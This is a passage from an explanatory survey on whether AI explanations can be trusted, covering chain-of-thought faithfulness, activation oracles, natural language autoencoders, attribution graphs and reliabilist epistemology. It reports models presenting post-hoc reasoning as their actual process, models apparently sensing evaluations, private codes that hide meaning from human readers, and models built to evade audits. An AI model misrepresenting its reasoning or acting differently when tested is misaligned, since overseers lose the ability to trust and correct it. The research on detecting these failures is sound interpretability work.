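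The hint test mainly tests whether an explanation is complete. Zaman and Srivastava have cautioned that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that an explanation can leave out a cause without containing anything false. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits as taught in school, but didn't mention that it had also used a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. Barez and colleagues class such omissions as "lossy, not false". The trigonometry derivation is worse, because the model fitted the calculation to the answer but presented it as the way it had reached the answer.

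They reply to Zaman and Srivastava that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still a dangerous risk. Whether that is right depends on what the reader of the reasoning wants to know. A hospital checking whether a diagnosis rests on an irrelevant cue mainly needs the reasoning to be complete. If a model acknowledged the cues it used only 25% of the time, its failure to mention one would be almost no evidence that it hadn't used it. A student checking a proof, however, needs only the written steps.

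A model's stated reasoning can help people predict what it will do even when that reasoning is incomplete. In the observer test described earlier, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that self-explanations improve predictions. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 post cited by *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) that a chain of thought may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful". These findings are compatible with the hint test, because a model could describe its usual considerations well enough to improve most predictions and still leave out the unusual one that decided a particular case.

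Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but they object to work that relies on them for more. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought. In 21.7% of the papers, the central claims depended on the chains of thought accurately describing how the models reached their answers. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

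### How activation oracles learn to answer questions

When a model leaves something out of its reasoning, researchers can look for it in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next for every token (a word or part of a word).

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about one million examples, each pairing saved activations with the desired answer. They knew the answers because they knew the text that had produced the activations. The oracle was trained to answer questions about a hidden instruction in the prompt, make yes-or-no classifications, and predict neighbouring words.

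The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. If $r$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $h$ is an activation from the model under study, the oracle continues with

$$\tilde{r} = r + s\,\lVert r \rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $s$ is normally 1. Only the direction of $h$ enters, stretched to the length of $r$, so that the total stays within the range the oracle is used to.

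The oracles could be trained only on questions whose answers the trainers knew, but auditors want to ask questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether a model has a hidden objective. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles generalised to unfamiliar settings and matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, were more cautious about oracles they trained with a simpler recipe. Rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented a reason involving memorable brand names. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made four changes to the training to reduce invented and vague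 answers. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, though the oracles became much easier to use.

### Confidence scores for oracles

An oracle that is often wrong would be more useful if its answers came with a trustworthy measure of confidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five such measures on four oracles. They used models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it, so that a correct answer had to come from the activations. They tested each combination of oracle and measure on 6,000 samples, combining 20 words, 100 prompts to the model and 3 ways of asking the oracle. The oracles named the right word in 17% to 65% of the samples.

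| Measure of confidence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | The probability the oracle gave to its own answer | Well calibrated after rescaling on labelled examples |
| Agreement | The share of 20 sampled answers that are the same | Best calibrated for answers in free text |
| Stated number | The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | No useful signal on any oracle |
| Fixed labels | The probabilities of five labels, from "very low" to "very high" | Some useful signal |
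| Forced choice | The probability of each of the 20 candidate words | Most accurate, and best at separating right answers from wrong ones |

*Calibration* means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In one example, the secret word was "blue", and an oracle stated 100% confidence in both its right answer and its wrong one. Confidence based on agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. On average, that oracle stated higher confidence when it was wrong.

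A calibrated confidence score can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. An oracle that was right 41% of the time and always reported 41% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its score would be the same for every answer. Forced choice separates right answers from wrong ones best because it removes generic words such as "secret" as alternatives to the real answer. It more than doubled accuracy on some oracles.

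Forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective seldom has. If the correct answer isn't on the list, the method still picks a candidate, and the confidences still add up to 100%. Without a list, agreement is the better option. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled secret words to tune the agreement method, but an auditor would have to find labelled cases of the same kind as the question being investigated.

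The 6,000 samples also contain less information than 6,000 independent samples would, because 300 of them come from each secret-word model. If samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.3, the 6,000 would be worth about 66 independent samples by the earlier formula for clustered cases. The measures fell into roughly the same order on all four oracles, which is reassuring, but the accuracy figures generalize less well. On one oracle, reading activations from halfway through the network instead of three-quarters of the way cut accuracy from 41% to 6%.

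### Training a description to rebuild an activation

Unlike an oracle, a *natural language autoencoder* learns without labelled answers. Its verbaliser describes an activation $h$ in a short text, and its reconstructor uses that text to produce an estimate $\hat{h}$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both as copies of the model under study and first trained them on summaries in which Claude guessed what a model would be attending to at a given point in a text. They then rewarded the verbaliser for texts that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation closely, and penalised it for drifting too far from its initial way of writing.

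They measured success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. For three Claude models, the final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score doesn't show that the text is true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this with a relabelling. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that swaps words consistently, for example by exchanging "approved" and "refused" wherever they occur. Suppose the verbaliser applies $\sigma$ to every text $z$ and the reconstructor $R$ first reverses it. Then

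$$R\bigl(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))\bigr) = R(z),$$

so every reconstruction is the same as before, while a human reader is told the opposite about each approval and refusal. No score based on reconstruction can detect the swap.

The proof shows that such private codes are possible, but it doesn't show that training produces them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, and the score fell only slightly. Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) did find codes in all five standard runs on artificial data, where the verbaliser used false wording that only its own partner could interpret. Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in one of two released autoencoders. Codes are therefore a risk, but they don't seem to be the main reason descriptions contain false claims.

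A more common reason is that a false detail may not make the reconstruction worse. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder's descriptions with a false alternative, and the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses claims that matter. Still, the descriptions kept their score when paraphrased and lost it when Dingeto masked the words that carried the content, so the reconstructor was probably relying on the gist.

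In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner initially trained an autoencoder on descriptions that they had asked Claude to make entirely false, then rewarded reconstruction as usual. Of the resulting autoencoder's claims, 99.3% were implausible, but it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that had started normally. In another experiment, they added the same sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage, to every one of Claude's ordinary descriptions. Training on reconstruction removed it in fewer than 100 steps. A fixed sentence uses up limited space without revealing anything about the activation, whereas a false statement that varies with the text can still help identify that text.

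Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Zhang and Turner trained another autoencoder on only the paragraph about that word, and it scored 0.67. A few correct words can therefore account for nearly the whole score, leaving the other claims unchecked.

### How many claims are false, and which hold up

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation, the invention of details, in four released autoencoders. One AI judge compared each claim in a description with the text that had produced the activation. Another saw only the description and answered questions about the text, such as its topic or whether it contained a certain name.

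| Model under study | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

The descriptions are mostly unsupported but still informative. For a text that gave a performer's real name, one description offered three different wrong names, but a reader could still tell from them together that the text was about someone's real name.

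These percentages may overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation. If a model predicts that a certain word will come next, a description that mentions the word could be accurate even though the word isn't in the text. But this doesn't easily account for a wrong name presented as a quotation.

More training on reconstruction doesn't solve the problem of confabulation. Confabulation rose with the reconstruction score in all three autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, and Zhang and Turner saw the share of plausible claims fall from 21% to 7.6%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders. Lek and colleagues propose giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewarding the text for helping to remove the noise. This limited the growth in confabulation without eliminating it.

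Broad claims are the most reliable. Zhang and Turner cite figures for the autoencoder of Claude Opus 4.6, which show that 64% of its claims about a theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those that named an entity such as a person and 24% of those that gave a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims repeated in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to repeated claims.

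The advice to treat themes as the safest claims may not apply to activation oracles. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked oracles about the gist and the details of short texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the oracles scored 0.38 for gist and 0.47 for detail on activations from a Llama model, and 0.45 and 0.54 on activations from a Mistral model. This task differs from a verbaliser's, because a question about a detail specifies what to look for, whereas a verbaliser has to select which details to include.

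Rewarding truth directly helps up to a point. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that an AI judge could verify. False claims became less common when they applied it briefly at the end of training, but the descriptions became vague when they applied it throughout. For a notice about Korean classes at Cornell, the ordinary autoencoder's description named two wrong universities, while the description from the one rewarded for truth throughout training mentioned an "academic event or presentation announcement" at a "likely university setting". The vaguer description was less likely to be wrong because it claimed less, as with a surrogate that covers only a tiny region.

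### Claims about what the model is thinking

The rates above are for claims that a judge can check against a text. Auditors are usually more interested in claims about the model, such as that it suspects it is being tested, and there is no text to check these against.

Researchers can test some explanations of language models by changing the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". A text description of the model's activation at the line break suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, changed the rhymes to match, and used a reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and ended it with "mouse" or "house" in about half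 of cases.

This shows that the description's content can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model had a plan or a belief. The added activation may simply act like a new instruction in the prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes this objection to a similar experiment, in which editing "rewarded" to "penalised" changed which numbers a model chose.

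The evidence that descriptions reveal when a model suspects it is being tested without saying so has a similar gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as suspicious if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts were suspicious on 10 of 16 evaluations. This share fell when they made prompts more realistic and rose when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness of testing. But an internal state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked could produce the same pattern. The comparison with ordinary use is also imprecise. They flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts (4%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so a rate slightly above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence that the model is more suspicious there than in ordinary use.

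Denamganaï tested how well descriptions help a reader reject a false account. For each of about 95 conversations, an AI judge had to pick a true summary from alternatives with one or two altered claims. Scores were scaled so that 0% was the result with shuffled evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. Judges reading the descriptions scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another, compared with 92% to 100% for judges reading the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation they came from, consistent with the finding that themes are more reliable than details.

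Readers can't tell from the conversation whether a hint caused an answer, so a description of activations could add most here. Denamganaï found that a simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing tried to detect hint influence in a different model, and none of their improvements to the autoencoder helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under a different prompt. They cite as support Karvonen and colleagues' *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), in which tools that read activations, including autoencoders, predicted the effects of prompt changes no better than the transcript alone. Denamganaï's classifier suggests that, at least in some models, the activations do contain this information but the verbaliser's descriptions omit it.

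Descriptions of activations have worked better as a source of leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for and found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They also had an AI auditor look for the cause of a model's deliberately trained misbehaviour. With an autoencoder, the auditor could succeed without access to the training data, which it could not do reliably with earlier tools. The engineer in the earlier example needed only about 9% of leads to be good, so even claims that are right 24% of the time are worth following up.

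An autoencoder may be less reliable when applied to anything other than the activations of the model it was trained on. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried several such uses in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. The autoencoders mostly still worked on lightly retrained versions of their original models, although reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model. When they fed in the difference between a secret-word model's activations and the original model's, the descriptions revealed most of the secret words.

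### Circuits and attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* is a circuit drawn for one prompt. Its nodes are features (here, patterns of internal activity that researchers have labelled), and its arrows show how much each feature contributed to the next. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew one for Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento".

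The graph describes a substitute network that imitates the model using parts people can read. A claim about the graph could therefore be true of the substitute but false of the model. The swap is a better test because the researchers measure its effect on the original model's answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats this as the best standard available, but notes that each graph takes a lot of human work.

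The method also often produces nothing usable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even if 90% of the usable accounts were true, the chance of getting a true account of a randomly chosen prompt would be less than 23%.

To score a circuit, researchers usually switch off the rest of the network, an operation called *ablation*, and measure how much of the original behaviour remains. They have to decide what "off" means. Suppose a network computes the loan score with one unit for the joint penalty, one for the delinquency and one for the inquiries, and a proposed circuit contains only the first two. For the applicant with all four problems, whose score is 9.5, the result depends on the value given to the inquiries unit:

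| Value of the inquiries unit | Score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7 | 74% |
| Its average over all sixteen applications, 1.25 | 8.25 | 87% |
| Its value for another applicant with many inquiries, 2.5 | 9.5 | 100% |

A tester who required 80% would reject the circuit in the first case and accept it in the other two. A tester who checked only the decision would accept it in all three, since every score is above 6. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the scores of published circuits in real language models are similarly sensitive to details of the ablation. A circuit's score should therefore be reported with the ablation used, just as a SHAP value should be reported with its baseline.

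A simplified explanation may also fail on new kinds of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) compared trained networks with simplified versions of them. Even versions that closely matched the originals on familiar data could differ from them on data of a different kind.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested how far one well-known circuit holds outside its original prompts. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, can complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Munigety ran the model on a sentence with different names, then copied in the activity of one component from the original run. The component's *recovery* is

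$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{altered}}{\text{original} - \text{altered}},$$

where each term is the model's preference for the original answer in that run. One component had a recovery of 1.02, which means that it restored the whole preference by itself. After Munigety reworded the sentences, its recovery was still 0.96. These figures aren't shares of a total, because other components also had positive recoveries.

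Munigety also identified fifteen features that each responded strongly to a particular name. Switching one off weakened the model's preference for that name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. With all fifteen off at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts, so the features contributed to its answers but were not necessary for most prompts.

On reworded prompts, the features still responded to their names but affected the output much less. The claim "this feature detects Mary" therefore held for a wider range of prompts than "this feature makes the model answer Mary". A researcher who checked only which inputs activated the feature would have had no reason to doubt either claim.

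## What a reliable method justifies a user in believing

Suppose an auditor knows that an explanation method is 90% reliable for a certain lender's models and receives one explanation from the method. The auditor's confidence in that explanation should depend on what it claims, how common such claims are among the method's errors, and who chose the case.

### Belief from a reliable process

Process reliabilism, the theory that gave rise to the generality problem, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, calls reliabilism one of the leading theories of justification, though it has well-known problems. Goldman (1979) gave the classic statement in *What Is Justified Belief?*, where he argued that justification depends on what causes a belief. In one of his examples, Humperdink learns from an untrustworthy logic teacher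 that any statement with at least 40 alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. He applies this rule to a statement that includes the alternative "I exist". Nobody could believe that statement and be wrong, but Humperdink's belief is unjustified because it came from a bad rule.

Goldman also left open whether people with justified beliefs can say what justifies them. An auditor might therefore be justified in believing "the delinquency raised this score" without understanding how SHAP calculated the attribution. An auditor who believed the same claim only because it sounded plausible would, like Humperdink, be unjustified even though the claim was true.

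*Grounds for trust* (2019) applied Goldman's theory to computer simulations, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended it to machine learning. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, illustrate the idea with two bird-watchers, an expert and a novice, who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The expert is justified, even though they can't describe the mental process involved, but the novice is not, because they guessed. Smart and colleagues think people who rely on opaque models implicitly reason this way. On this view, an explanation method can also be opaque, provided it is reliable.

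*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* stresses that the justification is *defeasible*, meaning that further evidence can override it. Sometimes this evidence is just a more detailed breakdown of the method's success rate.

### A 90% method whose warnings are usually wrong

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that if an algorithm is over 90% accurate, a belief based on its output has over a 90% chance of being true. It adds that reliabilists about computation advise caution about this inference. The inference works for an output picked at random, but it can fail badly for outputs of a particular kind.

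Suppose a method checks whether lending models use a protected attribute, such as an applicant's religion. Only 2% of models do. The method detects 90% of those and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Doesn't use it | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

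The method is right about 900 of the 1,000 models, so its reliability is 90%. But only 18 of its 116 flags are correct, or about 16%. When it doesn't flag a model, it is right 99.8% of the time. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models that use the attribute, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}.$$

Better detection would barely help, because even if a method caught all 20 models, only 17% of its flags would be correct. To make 90% of flags correct at the original detection rate, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.2%.

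The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *global* reliability, a method's success across all or many of its uses, from *local* reliability, its success in situations like the one at hand. The 90% is a global figure, and it is a poor guide to whether a single flag is correct. It is also a poor measure of the method's value, since a program that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

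The 16% figure also depends on where the model came from. If the auditor examines only lenders with a history of discrimination complaints, and 30% of their models use the attribute, the same method's flags are right 79% of the time. To work out how likely a flag is to be right, an auditor needs to know how common the problem is as well as the method's error rates.

A flag that is right 16% of the time raises the probability of misuse to almost eight times what it was before the test. That doesn't justify accusing a lender, but it is enough for the engineer in the earlier example, who needed only 9% of leads to be good. If a second method with the same error rates also flags the model, and its errors are independent of the first method's, the probability of misuse rises to 62%.

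### When someone has a stake in the result

All these figures assume that nobody chose the cases to get a particular result. Suppose a lender has 1,000 explanations, 900 of them faithful, and shows a regulator the 100 that make its model look best. If 50 of those are false, only 50% of the explanations the regulator sees are faithful, compared with 90% overall. Durán points out that developers can similarly manufacture high accuracy for a model by carefully selecting the data. He therefore defines reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, which a good track record on chosen cases doesn't establish.

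The success rate can also change if someone designs the model with the explanation method in mind. A developer who wants to hide the use of a protected attribute may build a model on which the method's detection rate is far below 90%. If it fell to 10%, the same as the false-alarm rate, a flag would carry no information, because 2% of models would use the attribute whether or not they were flagged. Tests on models built by people with nothing to hide wouldn't reveal the lower detection rate.

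Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished cooperative from adversarial settings in a talk that Jessica, a writer for the blog Statistical Modeling, described. In a cooperative setting, an explanation's provider and its users both want it to be accurate. In an adversarial one, the provider may prefer a different explanation. A lender, for example, has little reason to reveal the facts that would help applicants change its decision. Because methods disagree and small changes to a model can alter its explanations, the lender can probably find an explanation that is faithful by some definition and still hides what matters. Von Luxburg concluded that trying to guarantee good explanations in adversarial settings has little value.

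That conclusion is too pessimistic for claims that an outsider can test. A regulator that can run the deployed model on applications of its own choosing can check whether paying down a card lowers the score by 4, even if the lender wants to mislead it. The conclusion is more convincing when the lender controls access to the model or the claim is about the model's internal computation.

### Justified belief and justified treatment

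An accurate prediction may not justify a decision based on it. Smart and colleagues argue that a decision to refuse a loan or keep a person in prison requires moral justification as well as a justified belief. The person affected must be able to challenge the decision, and someone must be answerable for it. A reliable but opaque model meets neither requirement. If a risk score settles the decision, the prisoner has no one to argue with or present extenuating circumstances to. A statistic about re-arrests among 10,000 similar prisoners also doesn't explain why this prisoner is likely to be re-arrested.

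An explanation method gives people reasons they can dispute, but this doesn't solve the problem if the only evidence for the method is its success rate. Learning that 95% of notices are accurate doesn't help an applicant whose notice is false. The applicant needs someone to check that particular notice. Smart and colleagues similarly propose surrounding models with human procedures for challenge and review.

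Their argument shows that reliability isn't sufficient for moral justification. Reliability still matters, though, because an applicant whose notice gives false reasons will contest the wrong facts on appeal.

### The charge of rationalisation

Some critics hold that post-hoc explanations don't justify any belief about a model because they are rationalisations, invented after the event. Babic and colleagues, writing about AI in health care, called the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs the objection as follows:

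1. The explanation is a model that computes a different function from the original.
2. It doesn't match the original model's behaviour perfectly.
3. An explanation that differs from the original in both ways probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Post-hoc explanations therefore don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

The first two premises are true of LIME and other surrogates, though not of proven sufficient reasons. Fleisher accepts both and denies that such differences prevent understanding. Scientists routinely learn from *idealisations*, which are deliberate misrepresentations in a model. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact. A standard explanation of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but people who learn the law and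 the explanation understand gases and bats better.

Fleisher gives three signs that a misrepresentation is a useful idealisation, and finds all of them in LIME. It *simplifies* by replacing a network with a short formula. It *flags* what makes little difference by setting unimportant features to zero or greying out parts of a photograph. It *focuses* on one pattern, the effect of small changes to the input being explained, and ignores others that are just as real. Fleisher treats these signs as evidence only when the explanation also predicts well, since a bad explanation can also be simple.

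Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree that simplified explanations can provide understanding, but they doubt that users can meet Mittelstadt and colleagues' condition of knowing where an approximation fails. Someone who explains a neural network with LIME doesn't know how the network works, and so can't tell which omissions are harmless. This is a serious difficulty, though people studying a network can at least run it on almost any input.

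Fleisher's argument therefore refutes the claim that post-hoc explanations can never provide understanding. It doesn't show that a given LIME explanation provides it, and Fleisher concedes that successful uses may be relatively rare so far, because people can manipulate the methods and different methods give conflicting explanations.

### Telling idealisation from deception

A simplification can also mislead people about exactly what they want to know. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution that treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This saved computation but put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the simplification.

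Sullivan proposes a test for separating idealisations from deceptive explanations. An evaluator first asks what kind of idealisation suits the explanation's purpose, then turns the aims of that idealisation into rules the explanation can pass or fail, and finally checks whether users understand the explanation's purpose and limits. A failure at any stage, or a mismatch between stages, counts against the explanation.

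As a working hypothesis, Sullivan assumes that explanation methods attempt *minimalist* idealisation, which distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan considers three rules for checking this, which we can apply to the loan model:

| Rule | What it requires | Result on the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The explanation gives the same output as the model for every input | The weighted sum that was never more than 1 point off fails, because it gives the wrong decision for 4 of 16 applications |
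| Elimination | Removing features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged | "Delinquency, inquiries" fails for the applicant with all four problems, but "short history, high utilisation, delinquency" passes |
| Probability | Another rule holds with a probability above some threshold | The weighted sum satisfies the map rule for 75% of applications, so it passes at a threshold of 0.7 and fails at 0.8 |

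The elimination rule comes closest to what a refused applicant would want to know, because it identifies notices that omit a problem the refusal depended on. But an explanation that calls every feature relevant passes automatically, so the rule has to be combined with a preference for short explanations.

Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods often fail as minimalist idealisations. This conclusion is based on published results rather than new experiments. In one comparison, for example, the best method's agreement with the original model only approached 85%. Sullivan knew of no experimental test of elimination, but the sufficiency score for rationales is close to one. Proven sufficient reasons satisfy the rule by definition, so at least some post-hoc explanations pass. Sullivan also allows that methods might succeed as a different kind of idealisation, in which several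 imperfect models each capture one aspect of the original. That might suit engineers, but conflicting explanations could confuse everyone else.

The most useful part of the test may be the requirement to consider an explanation's purpose. Suppose a lender refused a loan mainly because of the applicant's gender, but paying down a credit card would also have secured it. "Pay down your card" is good advice, and Sullivan would accept leaving out gender if the lender clearly presented it as advice. But the lender would be concealing discrimination if it gave the card debt as the reason for the refusal.

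### Faithful or acceptably unfaithful

Fleisher defends LIME's explanations while calling them unfaithful, but whether they are unfaithful depends on which claim a reader takes from them. An idealised explanation can be faithful as a limited claim about a model's behaviour even if it is unfaithful as a literal description of the model. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely assumes that gas molecules don't interact, yet it may predict the pressure of a gas to within 1% at low pressure and high temperature. Similarly, the loan model doesn't actually add up four weighted features, but when LIME uses a narrow weighting, its explanation correctly shows how much correcting any one problem lowers this applicant's score.

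Reliability figures are harder to interpret if an explanation counts as faithful whenever its distortions are acceptable for its purpose. Suppose a surrogate gives gender a weight of zero because its true effect is only 0.1 points. This barely matters to an applicant who wants to know the main obstacles to a loan, but it gives the wrong answer to a regulator who wants to know whether the model uses gender at all. It is clearer to say that "gender has an effect of less than 0.5 points" is true and "the model ignores gender" is false, and then ask which claim the reader needs.

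This also limits how far the defence of idealisation applies to refusal notices. Fleisher holds that when a lender owes someone the reasons for a decision, it must give the reasons that actually led to it.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model because they hope to learn about whatever it predicts, such as a disease. The full argument that Oh and Jin give against this inference is:

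1. Testing a model's accuracy compares its predictions with real outcomes.
2. Testing an explanation's faithfulness compares the explanation with the model.
3. Neither test examines the structure of the phenomenon, meaning the causes and mechanisms behind the outcomes.
4. Two models can predict every outcome correctly, and have faithful explanations, when only one of them works as the phenomenon does.
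5. A scientist with the wrong model would get the same test results as a scientist with the right one, so those results can't justify a belief about structure.
6. No combination of accuracy and faithfulness therefore justifies such a belief.

They support the argument with three cases. In the first, a real one, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Heatmaps highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The networks did rely on these markers, since swapping them between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches did. But the markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

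A wider test exposed that mistake, but wider tests might not expose every such mistake. If sick patients were positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital researchers could reach, a model that relied on posture would pass every accuracy test. A faithful explanation would usefully reveal that the model used posture, but a reader would need medical knowledge to recognise that posture isn't part of the disease. In the last case, a model's outputs match the phenomenon on every possible input, but the model computes them differently, as a network that memorised the loan scores would.

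Premise 5 is the weakest step. Any fallible method sometimes gives the same evidence for a false belief as for a true one. For example, the auditor who receives a false explanation from a 90% reliable method cannot tell it from a true one. If that were enough to remove justification, nobody could justifiably rely on any fallible method. A reliabilist would instead ask how often the whole procedure, from training a model to reading its explanation, leads to true beliefs about the world.

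That reply doesn't justify the inference in practice. Suppose a method describes models faithfully 90% of the time, but only 30% of accurate models share the structure of what they predict. If the two are independent, only 27% of explanations will faithfully describe a model with the right structure. Tests of accuracy and faithfulness can't establish the 30% figure, so it requires separate evidence. Oh and Jin also consider it normal for machine-learning models to predict a phenomenon in a way that differs from how the phenomenon works. Their conclusion is therefore sound as a claim about what current evidence supports, even if premise 5 is too strong.

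They accept that an accurate model can justify belief in its *predictions*. They also consider building known causes into a model so that its explanation must reflect them. This can work, but the knowledge of those causes then comes from the researchers' assumptions rather than the explanation.

Oh (2024) had earlier taken a more favourable view, arguing in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that post-hoc methods can produce scientific knowledge if researchers state the limits of their approximations and test the resulting ideas empirically. The main example was a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreatic tissue. The best model relied mostly on nerve structures and two less-studied types of cell, rather than on the insulin-producing beta cells that research had emphasised. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues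 then measured the tissue directly and found that, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass, islets (clusters of hormone-producing cells) were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

Both papers require evidence from outside the model, so they differ mainly in how much credit they give the explanation. Oh describes post-hoc methods as potentially legitimate sources of knowledge, whereas Oh and Jin hold that they can at most supply hypotheses, and only when theory, other evidence or a possible test gives a reason to take them seriously. The diabetes study fits Oh and Jin's view better. The explanations suggested where to look, but the measurements are what justify believing that the islets and fat cells are closer together. Oh acknowledges relying on this single study and not settling how to measure whether an explanation's stated limits are adequate.

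Oh and Jin list several kinds of evidence that could support a claim about structure: independent theory, agreement with systems whose workings scientists already know, earlier support for the proposed mechanism, and interventions on the phenomenon itself. For the X-ray model that relied on posture, researchers could check whether its predictions still hold in a ward that images every patient in the same position. For diabetes, the measured distances don't show that fat cells damage the islets, since the disease might cause fat to build up around them. To find out, researchers would have to change the fat cells or block their signals and see whether the islets work differently.
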